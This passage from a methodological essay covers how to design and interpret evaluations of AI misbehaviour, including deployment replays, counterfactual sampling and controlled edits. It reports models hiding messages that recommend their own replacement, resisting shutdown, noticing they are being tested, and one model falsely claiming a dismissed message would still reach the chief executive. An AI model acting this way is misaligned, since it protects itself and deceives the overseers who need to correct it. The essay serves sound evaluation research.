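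How representative the trials must be for a claim about an effect depends on how much the effect varies. If a recommendation of replacement raised the rate of hiding by the same amount in every office, the trials could use any offices, provided both conditions used the same ones. With ten offices, ten runs per condition in each office and the variances used above, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 13 if each condition had its own ten offices. But effects often vary. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training, its success rate had risen by 14.5 percentage points on banking-support tasks but by only 3.9 on retail tasks. Even in banking support, 28 of the 104 tasks had lower observed success rates afterwards. A claim about the average effect therefore also needs a defined population.

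### Who defines the population

Changing the population can change the general rate as much as changing the model does. If the second kind of office in the earlier example made up three-quarters of the population rather than one-quarter, the general rate would be 65% instead of 35%, with no change in the assistant. NIST's generalized accuracy also depends on the population in this way.

Brunswik never fully solved this problem. He acknowledged that the 1944 study had no precisely defined population, and Hoffrage and Hertwig quote his concession that its situations might "not be perfectly representative of 'life'". *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (Hogarth, 2005) describes Brunswik's demands as a high methodological standard.

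Hammond advises starting with the features that, according to some theory, would change the result if the researcher ignored them, much as pollsters make sure their samples have the right mix of ages. For the message-sorting assistant, those might include the sender's rank and whether anyone checks the dismissed messages. This makes the choice explicit but leaves open whose circumstances count. The executive cares about one inbox, the developer cares about all its customers, and a regulator may care mainly about the few offices where a hidden message could do serious harm. All three can correctly report different rates for the same assistant, so each rate needs a description of the population it covers.

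Experimental psychologists also told Brunswik's followers that they did not want to generalise beyond the laboratory, only to test their hypotheses. Hammond considered this the hardest objection to answer. The same argument is a good defence of an AI trial that tests whether a safeguard ever fails, but the evaluator then cannot say how often the safeguard would fail in use.

### Trials built from real use

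The population can be taken from records of what users did instead of being invented, as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and compares the forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

Across all 20 kinds, the replays predicted the direction of large changes (by a factor of at least 1.5) 84% of the time. The 92% mentioned earlier covers only the kinds that OpenAI could also forecast with a test made of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. That test was right only 54% of the time. Its prompts also came from real users, so the replays' advantage seems to come from sampling conversations evenly rather than picking difficult ones. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of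 two to five of the real ones.

For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which takes much less compute. That assumption was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours it. The replays were closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

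The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any remaining gap between replay and reality had to come from the replay software and tools, not from a change in what users asked. Flaws in the software and tools were the main cause of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. So a representative sample of conversations is not enough if the model continues them in an unrealistic environment.

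That is a bigger problem for agents, whose runs can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of its own employees' work with a coding agent. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the third model wrongly picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the original run, the files as they stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

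Replays also look less like tests to the model. For similar reasons, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in deployment.

Outside evaluators rarely have a company's logs. OpenAI tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for a single decision.

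### Situations missing from the record

A log covers only recorded uses. OpenAI's main study left out business accounts, API use, and conversations with file attachments, so it would probably not cover an assistant that a firm had built to sort an executive's messages.

The old system also affects which requests appear in the record of past use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the examples of requests that users never submitted because the system was slow and tasks that operators handled by hand. Colleagues who want to replace the assistant may similarly be careful not to say so in messages that it sorts. The log would then contain few such messages, and those might come from unusually careless senders.

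Some situations are missing only because they are rare. The OpenAI researchers suggest sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message in 10,000 recommends replacing the assistant. The evaluator could collect 500 such messages and find that the assistant hides 50 of them. That is 10% of these messages, which adds one hidden message per 100,000 to the overall rate. The correction works only if the evaluator knows how common such messages are.

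When there are too few real cases to collect, an evaluator can build scenarios whose measurable features match the real population. Hammond called this formal situational sampling. In a study that Dhami and colleagues describe, Hammond and others asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 roads. The researchers took most of the roads' features, such as lane width, from official records and measured the rest from videotapes, so that features that occur together on real roads also occurred together in the experiment. For the message-sorting assistant, an evaluator could take the number of messages, the senders' ranks and the usual tone from real inboxes, and invent only the recommendation. This method also helps when the real situation is too dangerous to stage, because the surroundings can be realistic while the tools are harmless imitations.

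Trials of a future situation cannot be matched to records, because none exist yet. If next year's assistant can delete messages permanently or negotiate with suppliers, this year's inboxes do not show what people will ask of it or what opportunities it will have. The OpenAI researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. An evaluator can define a population of plausible future scenarios and estimate a rate over it. But whether that rate applies to the real future depends on an argument about which features will matter, which the evaluator cannot make just by running more trials.

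## What "would have done" means for a model that samples its output

Suppose an assistant hid a colleague's recommendation last Tuesday, and the executive asks whether the assistant would have passed it on if the colleague had written more mildly. This question is about one past occasion, however well an evaluator samples scenarios.

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland defines the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, relative to an alternative c, as Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), the difference between the unit's responses to the two. But a unit can't get both t and c on the same occasion, so nobody can observe both responses. For example, a child who spends a school year on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend that year on the standard one.

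Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single unit. The other is to assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and that trying the switch in one position doesn't change what it does in the other. Nobody can prove such assumptions, and they look doubtful if the light has been flickering on and off by itself.

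An evaluator of an AI model has better grounds for these assumptions than almost any other experimenter. A run does not alter the model's weights, so once the evaluator has cleared the conversation and restored any files and databases, the first run cannot affect the second. At temperature 0, a second run with a changed input comes close to showing what the model would have done the first time, because the output depends only on the input, apart from rounding effects. Above temperature 0, the output also depends on random draws, and a reset does not restore the ones that helped determine the first output.

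How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator is studying how the model responds to a scenario in general or in one particular run. In the first case, the response is a rate, which the evaluator can estimate under both wordings by running each many times. In the second, the evaluator also needs to know what the same random draws would have produced with different wording.

### A fresh run as the answer

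Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), argues for leaving the luck out. If you asked a model for its favourite colour and now wonder what it would have answered about its favourite food, you can just ask it. Beckers calls this the simple semantics of counterfactuals. If x and y are the actual input and output, x* is the changed input and y* is a possible output, then

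P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*).

The left side is the probability that the model would have produced y*, given what happened. The actual output y does not appear on the right, so it carries no information about y*.

The argument for this treats chance as basic. Each token is a random draw whose probabilities depend on all the text before it. Tuesday's run shows which token followed Tuesday's text, but not which would have followed any other text. Changing the prompt changes the text before every output token, so every token is drawn anew. If the change comes partway through a run, for instance in the model's written reasoning, the tokens before it stand and all later ones are drawn anew.

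Unlike a language model's output, a search engine's reply to an agent may depend only on the query, not on the whole conversation. If the agent sent the same query in the changed run, Beckers's general theory would keep the search engine's reply from the original run. Beckers therefore limits the result to language models.

The simple semantics requires only querying the model, so it works for commercial systems whose sampling software is private.

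### Holding the noise fixed

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2024), independently took the other view. On their account, the input and some random numbers together produced the output, so asking what a different input would have produced means changing the input and keeping the numbers. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random numbers, it might thank the user for asking. With the original numbers, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender.

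This requires a sampler that specifies how the same random numbers act on different probabilities. Both groups use the Gumbel-max method, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, had developed for questions such as whether a patient would have lived under another treatment. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. The model computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
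2. For each of those tokens, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into g = −log(−log u), which statisticians call Gumbel noise.
3. The sampler adds each token's g to the logarithm of its probability.
4. The token with the largest total becomes the next token.

Each token is selected with the probability the model assigns it, so the output has the same distribution as in ordinary sampling. To get the counterfactual, the evaluator stores the noise, changes the input and repeats the procedure, using the stored noise instead of drawing new noise in step 2. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this to student writing, changing the target score in the prompt and reusing the noise so that the new text stays close to the old.

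Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant hides the colleague's message with probability 0.6, that milder wording would lower this to 0.3, and that a single token determines the decision. On Tuesday the noise was 0.37 for hiding the message and 0.09 for passing it on. The totals were log 0.6 + 0.37 = −0.14 for hiding and log 0.4 + 0.09 = −0.83 for passing on, so the assistant hid the message. With the milder wording and the same noise, the totals would have been log 0.3 + 0.37 = −0.83 and log 0.7 + 0.09 = −0.27, so it would have passed the message on. If the noise for hiding had been 1.5, it would have hidden the message with either wording.

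The method has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. The outcome switches from the actual one to another only if the change multiplied the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the actual outcome's. Not every sampler has this property. A common alternative divides a line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per outcome, each as long as the outcome's probability, and picks the outcome whose stretch contains a random number. Suppose outcomes A to D have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and B occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. If a change makes the probabilities 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 belongs to C. C is then what "would have happened", even though B's probability stayed the same and C became less likely. If D came before C on the line, the answer would be D.

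Most logs contain the text of a run but not the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues use the text to sample what the noise could have been. For each token, their algorithm randomly draws noise from the values that would have produced the recorded token, then reuses it with the changed input. Repeating this gives a range of possible counterfactuals.

### What one pair of runs shows

When there are only two outcomes, counterfactual stability reduces the noise to a single number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The assistant hides the message if u is below its rate of hiding, which is 0.6 for the original wording and 0.3 for the milder one. If we know only that it hid the original message, u was somewhere below 0.6, and half of that range is below 0.3. So on shared noise it would still have hidden the milder message with probability 0.5, compared with 0.3 on the simple semantics.

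The choice also affects what an evaluator can learn by running both wordings once. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give formulas for such pairs. For rates p and q, with p the larger, the behaviour occurs in the p run and not in the q run with probability p(1 − q) on fresh noise and p − q on shared noise. For the message, the probabilities are:

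| Original wording, then milder wording | Fresh noise, rate falls to 0.3 | Fresh noise, rate stays at 0.6 | Shared noise, rate falls to 0.3 | Shared noise, rate stays at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides, then hides | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Hides, then passes on | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Passes on, then hides | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes on, then passes on | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

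Suppose a model hid a message, then passed it on when we softened the wording. If the two runs were sampled with independent noise, this is only weak evidence that the wording mattered. The pair of results occurs 42% of the time if the milder wording halves the rate of hiding and 24% of the time if the wording makes no difference, so it is only 1.75 times as likely if the wording matters. An evaluator who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should end up 64% confident that the wording matters.

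If both runs use the same random noise, the same pair of outcomes is impossible unless the change in wording altered some probability. So seeing it once proves that the wording affected something, which is much more than a pair of runs with independent noise can show. But the effect may be tiny. If the milder wording lowered the rate from 60% to 59%, one pair in a hundred with shared noise would still produce this result.

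The longer a text is, the more chances a small shift in token probabilities has to change a token, and each change affects the text that follows. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and ends up alone and in tears. They then changed the name to Maeve and reused the same sampling noise. The story stayed the same for a couple of sentences, then drifted, and Maeve ended up kissing a long-lost love. This pair of stories doesn't show that the name Lyra tends to produce sad endings. Ravfogel and colleagues saw a similar drift after changing the model instead of the text. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed the noise behind continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The new continuations differed from the old by an edit distance of 10% to 15%. A shared-noise pair is therefore hard to interpret without knowing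 how often trivial changes, or baseline edits, change the same decision.

### Whether the shared noise means anything

Beckers's main objection to coupling is that the answers depend on the choice of sampler, and a model's behaviour does not reveal which choice is right. Many samplers produce the same rates but give different counterfactual answers. In the message example, the assistant could hide the original message when u is below 0.6 and the milder one when u is above 0.7. Both rates are correct, but the assistant never hides the milder message at a value of u where it hides the original. Depending on the sampler, the probability that an assistant that hid the original would also have hidden the milder message ranges from 0 to 0.5, and Gumbel-max gives 0.5. Oberst and Sontag had already conceded that data cannot test such assumptions.

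Ravfogel and colleagues have a partial reply. They consider samplers that add independent noise from one distribution to each token's score and pick the token with the largest total. When there are more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. This singles out Gumbel-max within a family of models that economists and psychologists have long used to describe human choices. But it gives no reason to think that a particular company's sampler belongs to the family, and Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other mechanisms are possible.

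Beckers objects to using the model's actual sampler to avoid the problem, giving the example of a sampler that takes its seed from the time of day. Given the same alternative prompt, the model might then have written something quite different on Tuesday than on Wednesday. An answer that depends on such details is of little use to anyone who wants to understand the model. Advocates of Gumbel-max don't use the actual sampler anyway. They replace it with their own and assume that the model is still the same.

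The simple semantics also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the change is an extra comma that leaves every probability unchanged. The assistant hid the message without the comma, but on the simple semantics it would have hidden it with probability only 0.6 if the comma had been added. So there is a 40% chance that a comma with no influence on the model would have saved the message. Someone who regards each draw as pure chance can accept this, because a new draw might have gone either way. But it makes the simple semantics a poor tool for assigning blame.

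Beckers suggests adding stability without shared noise, by starting from the fresh-run probabilities, deleting the outcomes that stability rules out and rescaling the rest. This avoids some side effects of Gumbel-max, which can shift probabilities even where stability doesn't require it. In one of Beckers's examples with three possible outcomes, Gumbel-max turns a 40–60 split between two of them into 35–65. But Beckers's method distorts the overall rates, which shared noise always gets right. If the assistant hid the original message, stability rules nothing out, and it would have hidden the milder one with probability 0.3. If it passed the original on, stability rules out hiding the milder one. Since the assistant hides the original 60% of the time, the method implies that it would have hidden the milder message 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time, when its real rate for that message is 30%.

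### Fewer runs for the same comparison

Coupling is also useful in practice, whether or not its counterfactuals are true. The average difference between two conditions is the same on fresh and shared noise. In the table, 0.42 − 0.12 and 0.30 − 0 both give 0.30. But the variance of the difference is 0.45 per pair on fresh noise and 0.21 on shared noise, so 47 shared pairs are as informative as 100 fresh ones. The advantage is greatest for small effects. If the milder wording lowered the rate only from 60% to 55%, about 10 shared pairs would be as informative as 100 fresh ones.

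Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how many fewer samples are needed when comparing models with each other, which uses the same arithmetic. On multiple-choice questions in college computer science, sharing noise between a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same accuracy with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. Making a small edit to a prompt is probably closer to comparing very similar models, at least until the texts diverge.

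These savings require access to the model's token probabilities. With that access, an evaluator studying a single-token decision can read off both probabilities without sampling. Coupling helps more when the decision comes at the end of a long text.

The share of pairs that come out differently is not a reliable figure to report, because it depends on whether the noise is fresh or shared. In the table, it is 54% on fresh noise and 30% on shared noise for the same model and the same two messages. The choice of noise can even change a ranking. When another AI model judged pairs of answers to 500 user questions, Llama 8B tied for first with a compressed version of itself on independent noise but came first alone on shared noise.

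### Replaying an agent

Reusing the random seed is not enough to keep the noise aligned across the many turns of an agent's run. The sampler uses its noise in order, so if the changed turn is one token longer than the original, every later token gets the noise originally used for the token after it. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, label the noise by turn, line and position within the line, so that a run that loses alignment regains it at the next line.

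They used this to train agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. To judge whether a search query helped, they replaced it with another and let the agent continue. When the continuation used independent noise, the estimate had the wrong sign 21.7% of the time, making a harmful query look helpful or a helpful one look harmful. With shared noise, this fell to 6.9%. Their search tool always returned the same documents for the same query, so they didn't have to deal with randomness outside the model.

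Live environments also have randomness that nobody records. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station on an operator's instructions. They built a simulator of the network, inferred from the recorded run which random conditions had probably held, and replayed a different instruction under those conditions. Their predictions of data speed had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the full network. They defined the correct answer as a rerun with the original random seed, so the result is evidence that their method recovers the shared-noise counterfactual, but it leaves open whether an operator should want that counterfactual. For the message-sorting assistant, the environment includes the executive and the colleagues, and no simulator can recover the randomness behind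 what they wrote next.

### Tuesday's run and the model's tendency

A standing disposition concerns what the model does across many occasions, regardless of luck on any one of them. The simple semantics therefore suits an evaluator who wants to know how the assistant treats mildly worded recommendations, and the evaluator can find out by running them. A coupled run is also a legitimate run of the changed input, and coupling many pairs can reduce the number of runs a comparison needs. But it would be a mistake to read more into a coupled pair because it shares its noise with a real event. Coupling can also hinder the search for an explanation. Beckers points out that people looking for one want small changes that produce a very different output, and shared noise favours outputs that stay the same.

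The executive's question about Tuesday is different. It resembles what a court asks in a malpractice case, which is whether the patient would have been unharmed "but for" the doctor's error. Oberst and Sontag use this example to introduce their method. Holland warns that if effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit that matters, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". The coupled view fits the executive's question better because it holds everything about Tuesday fixed except the wording. If the operator stored the noise and nothing else in the run was random, replaying the run with the changed wording gives a yes or no answer.

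Even without the stored noise, the evaluator can tell the executive that there was at least a 50% chance that the milder wording would have saved the message. The assistant hides the original message 60% of the time and the milder one 30% of the time, so under any sampler, the milder wording would have saved the message in at least half of the cases where the assistant hid it. The simple semantics would put the chance at 70%, Gumbel-max at exactly 50%, and the sampler described earlier, under which the assistant never hides both messages, at 100%. More runs would give more precise estimates of the two rates, but they could not narrow the range of 50% to 100%.

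## Designing a counterfactual trial

The executive's question about Tuesday can't be answered exactly because nobody stored the noise. An evaluator who plans trials has more control. Suppose they want to test the effect claim, that the message-sorting assistant hides a message more often because the message recommends replacing the assistant. Before the first run, they need to decide what counts as hiding, what result would count against the claim, which feature to change, what to compare that change with and how many runs to make. They also need to record exactly which model they tested and when.

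### The claim and what would refute it

"The assistant protects itself" is a poor claim to test because an evaluator could reconcile it with almost any result. A better claim, with invented thresholds, is that across ten offices the assistant hides a message recommending its own replacement at least 20 percentage points more often than the same message recommending replacement of the company's auditor. A difference of less than 10 points would refute the claim, and a difference between 10 and 20 points would leave it undecided.

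*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of explanations for language models' behaviour, uses a similar gap. It tests claims that a particular edit to a prompt changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 points. The researchers count a claim as true only if the edit moved the measured rate by at least 50 points, and as false only if it moved the rate by at most 15, so sampling luck is unlikely to cause a claim to be mislabelled. One true claim was that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes whether a model misstates the function's range. The researchers also collected written explanations of each behaviour, which they often found compelling, but they scored only the measured edits because they thought many of the explanations were partly wrong.

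It helps to write the prediction down before the runs. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked language models whether they would give up one credit so that a partner received three. They told the models that three participants had reported the partner for keeping the credit, and gave this number as a percentage of all participants. They predicted that a DeepSeek model would give 40% of the time if the study had 40 participants and 68% if it had 200, plus or minus 20 points. The model gave 50% and 71% of the time. They also predicted that a Claude model's giving would hardly change with the number of participants, but this prediction failed all four of their tests. They list twelve failed or inconclusive outcomes along with the successes, so readers can judge how much weight to give the successes.

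### The scoring rule

Before reading any transcripts, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as hiding the message. The assistant might dismiss the message but mention it in a summary, or forward it with a note calling it unimportant. If the evaluator classifies such cases afterwards, knowing which condition each run came from, their expectations can affect the score.

Järviniemi and colleagues had an AI model judge whether each run matched a description of one specific act, such as suppressing a particular message, rather than whether the tested model had misbehaved. They refined the judge's instructions until errors were rare. Some runs still matched the description without being misbehaviour in the usual sense. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to review security alerts, but it recognised that the situation was a test and declined to take part. The run counted as misbehaviour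 because the model had not passed the alert on to a human. That score is correct if the question is whether alerts get through, but not if it is whether the model conceals things.

In another run, Claude Opus 4 dismissed a colleague's direct message asking the chief executive to cancel the assistant's rollout. It wrote that the message would reach the chief executive anyway, although it had been told in its instructions that dismissed messages are hidden. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the model was confused, had another reason or meant to mislead anyone reading its reasoning. If the scoring rule depends only on whether the message got through, researchers can score this run without knowing which explanation is right.

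The rule should also cover unfinished runs. If hiding a message made the software more likely to crash, leaving out the crashed runs would make hiding look rarer than it is. About 6% of the runs in the study did not finish. Järviniemi and colleagues checked the error messages and found that more than 95% of these failures came from problems with external infrastructure, such as fetching a model's API key, so they probably had little effect on the results.

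### Changing one feature

Järviniemi and colleagues argue for studying how the rate of a behavior changes rather than the rate itself. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario until a model resists being shut down. The model may have a tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may just have shown that enough adjustment can make a model do almost anything. Removing the shutdown threat and leaving everything else in place helps to separate these explanations.

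Their other example is a newly trained model that interferes with shutdown less often than its predecessors. It might care less about its own survival, or it might be less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. The two explanations predict different behavior under threats that don't look like a shutdown. A more direct test of self-preservation is to compare runs in which interference would save the model with runs in which it would achieve nothing.

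It can be hard to change only one feature. For the message-sorting assistant, the evaluator might replace the threatening message with a recommendation to buy a new printer. But an executive has less need to see a message about printers, so even a loyal assistant should dismiss it more often. The two messages would then differ in importance as well as threat, which could conceal a real effect of the threat. A recommendation to replace the auditor is a better alternative because an executive would want to see that too.

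The evaluator would then have three versions of the message, including one whose only purpose is to show how much a trivial change matters:

| Version | Key sentence in the message (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original | I recommend that we replace the assistant before the end of the quarter. |
| Target edit | I recommend that we replace the auditor before the end of the quarter. |
| Baseline edit | I suggest that we replace the assistant before the end of the quarter. |

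### Why a baseline edit is needed

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* what can go wrong without the third version. They gave a small DeepSeek-R1 model 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the gender, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable. Without the paraphrased version for comparison, the first rate could look like evidence of gender bias.

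Their explanation is that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment. The evaluator wants to change one variable, such as gender, but can only do so by changing words, and the model may respond to the words. Replacing "male" with "female" and replacing every pronoun both change the patient's gender, but they may have different effects. So the effect of gender on the answer is not well defined until the evaluator specifies how the prompt expresses gender. A baseline edit gives some idea of how much change to expect from new wording alone, but it does not remove this problem.

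The baseline edit should change about as much of the text as the target edit. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home, and when they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. They therefore asked another model for paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the target edit, to within half a percentage point, and allowed it up to 50 attempts.

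They used this method to re-examine a published finding that language models are sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about treatment and two Llama models. Four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases or added colourful ones. Each combination of question, model and edit was scored with five measures of the change in the model's answers, which made 120 tests. Only 5 showed an effect significantly larger than the paraphrase's, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model, not gender.

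Repeating the unchanged prompt is not a sufficient control, because repeated runs show how much the output varies by chance but not how it responds to new wording. Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with the variation from sampling the original prompt ten times. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded that variation, but only 2 of those 14 held up when compared with paraphrases. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop.

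On DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, the raw differences were also substantial, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts was significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

To check that an effect could pass this test, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male. The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time, far more than after a paraphrase. The method also found a subtle effect when Qwen3-32B had to say whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This hardly ever changed the answer, because the log-odds varied so much between biographies, but the shift was consistent enough to detect.

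An edit that fails to beat a paraphrase may still have a real effect. With only 100 descriptions, a modest effect could go unnoticed, and a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too demanding. Long edits are also hard to match. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases were close enough in length, and the rest were too short. This makes the surviving results for colourful language a little less secure, since most colourful edits were this long.

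For the assistant, the direction of the change in hiding is a useful clue. Changing "recommend" to "suggest" might raise the rate of hiding in some offices and lower it in others, and these effects should roughly cancel out over many offices. If the threat matters, removing it should lower the rate in most of them. The evaluator can also compare the result with several baseline edits. If five paraphrases give rates between 27% and 36% (invented numbers), a rate of 10% for the auditor version stands out, but a rate of 25% does not.

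### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the threat raises the rate of hiding from 10% to 30%, they need about 60 runs of each version. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 runs of each, and detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,000. Wu and Xiao made 24 runs in most of their conditions, which they considered enough to tell rates near zero from rates near one. With 24 runs of each version, the evaluator would miss a rise from 10% to 30% more often than not.

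These figures assume that the runs are independent. The evaluator should spread the runs over all ten offices and use the same offices for every version.

A small pilot can show whether the behaviour occurs often enough to study. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), the researchers planned to include an agent from another company in one experiment, but dropped it under a rule they had set beforehand because 120 pilot runs showed none of the failures they were studying. They also planned to check 200 failed runs by hand, but found only 106 and checked them all. They reported both changes as departures from the plan, so readers can see which decisions they made after looking at data.

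### Twelve features at once

Järviniemi and colleagues varied twelve features together, drawing the value of each at random for every run, independently of the others. Runs with a threat, for example, therefore had on average the same mix of other features as runs without one, and a single run could contribute to all twelve comparisons. Changing one feature at a time would have required a new set of runs for each feature.

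They called six of the features strategic because these should matter to an agent that misbehaves to achieve a goal. They included the other six for comparison.

| Strategic features | Non-strategic features |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the model a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| Whether people's aims conflict with the model's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
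| Whether the model faces replacement or a milder threat | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | Label for the reasoning section |

The 11 environments came from six basic scenarios. Besides sorting a chief executive's messages, models had to filter spam, review security alerts and check whether copies of themselves had cheated in tests. A few features did not fit every environment. In the message-sorting scenario, for example, the researchers varied the threat through the three versions of the unwelcome message rather than separately. They collected 628,653 runs across 23 models.

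They analysed these with a logistic model, in which the probability of misbehaviour is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)))).

F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the twelve features, and each c is the amount a given value adds to the log-odds of misbehaviour. The general level of the log-odds is set by b. When the researchers combined data from several models and environments, they gave each model-environment pair its own b but used the same c's for all of them.

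If b is −3 and every c is zero, P is 4.7%. A feature that multiplies the odds by 1.5 adds about 0.41 to the log-odds and raises P to 7.0%. If P started at 50%, the same feature would raise it to 60%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer log-odds to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%.

To compare the two groups of features, they fitted the model with only the strategic features, only the non-strategic features, both, and neither. Suppose the strategic features alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic features alone by 50, and both together by 100 (invented numbers). The strategic features then add 60 units when added first and 50 when added second. The average is 55 of the 100 units, so their share of the explained behaviour is 55%.

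In the actual data, the strategic share was slightly over half, and for most models it fell between 30% and 70%. The researchers found no clear trend as models became more capable. The features with the largest effects were giving the model a goal, setting up a conflict with people's aims, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the institute's summary, reports that a goal or a conflict raised the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. When either had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects.

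Whether misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that the models may have missed the clues about consequences, which were often subtle, whereas the description of a threat or a conflict might run to several paragraphs.

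According to the institute's summary, the results support the view that earlier one-off examples partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, and I think rightly so. In one environment, a user asked the model to send an email opposing a hardware purchase, and some of the newest Claude models often asked for confirmation first. The researchers scored this as misbehaviour, and it accounted for much of the effect of goal conflict on capable models. When they excluded the four environments where the model's behaviour was easiest to explain innocently, the effects of goals and conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

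The logistic model also leaves much unexplained. For a few pairings of AI model and environment, the researchers ran many configurations 30 times each to estimate how predictable the behaviour could be. Even with features specific to each environment added, the logistic model captured on average about half of what was predictable, and the twelve main features alone often captured much less. A coefficient is therefore an average over many situations and may be a poor guide to any one of them.

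### Choosing a scenario because something happened in it

Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust some of their environments about a dozen times because the first versions typically showed no misbehaviour. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which a researcher selects a scenario because it produced a striking result and then uses that same result as evidence about what caused it.

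Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator writes 200 variants of the office scenario, each with a threat to replace the assistant. In every variant, the assistant hides the message 2% of the time, with or without the threat. The evaluator runs each variant once, and the assistant hides the message in about four. The evaluator picks one of these, removes the threat and runs it again. This time the assistant passes the message on.

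That result is almost no evidence that the threat caused the hiding. The assistant would pass the message on 98% of the time even if the threat made no difference, and 100% of the time if the threat were the whole cause, so the result is only 1.02 times as likely in the second case. The apparent drop in hiding is regression to the mean, because the evaluator picked a variant for its unusual result and the next result was an ordinary one.

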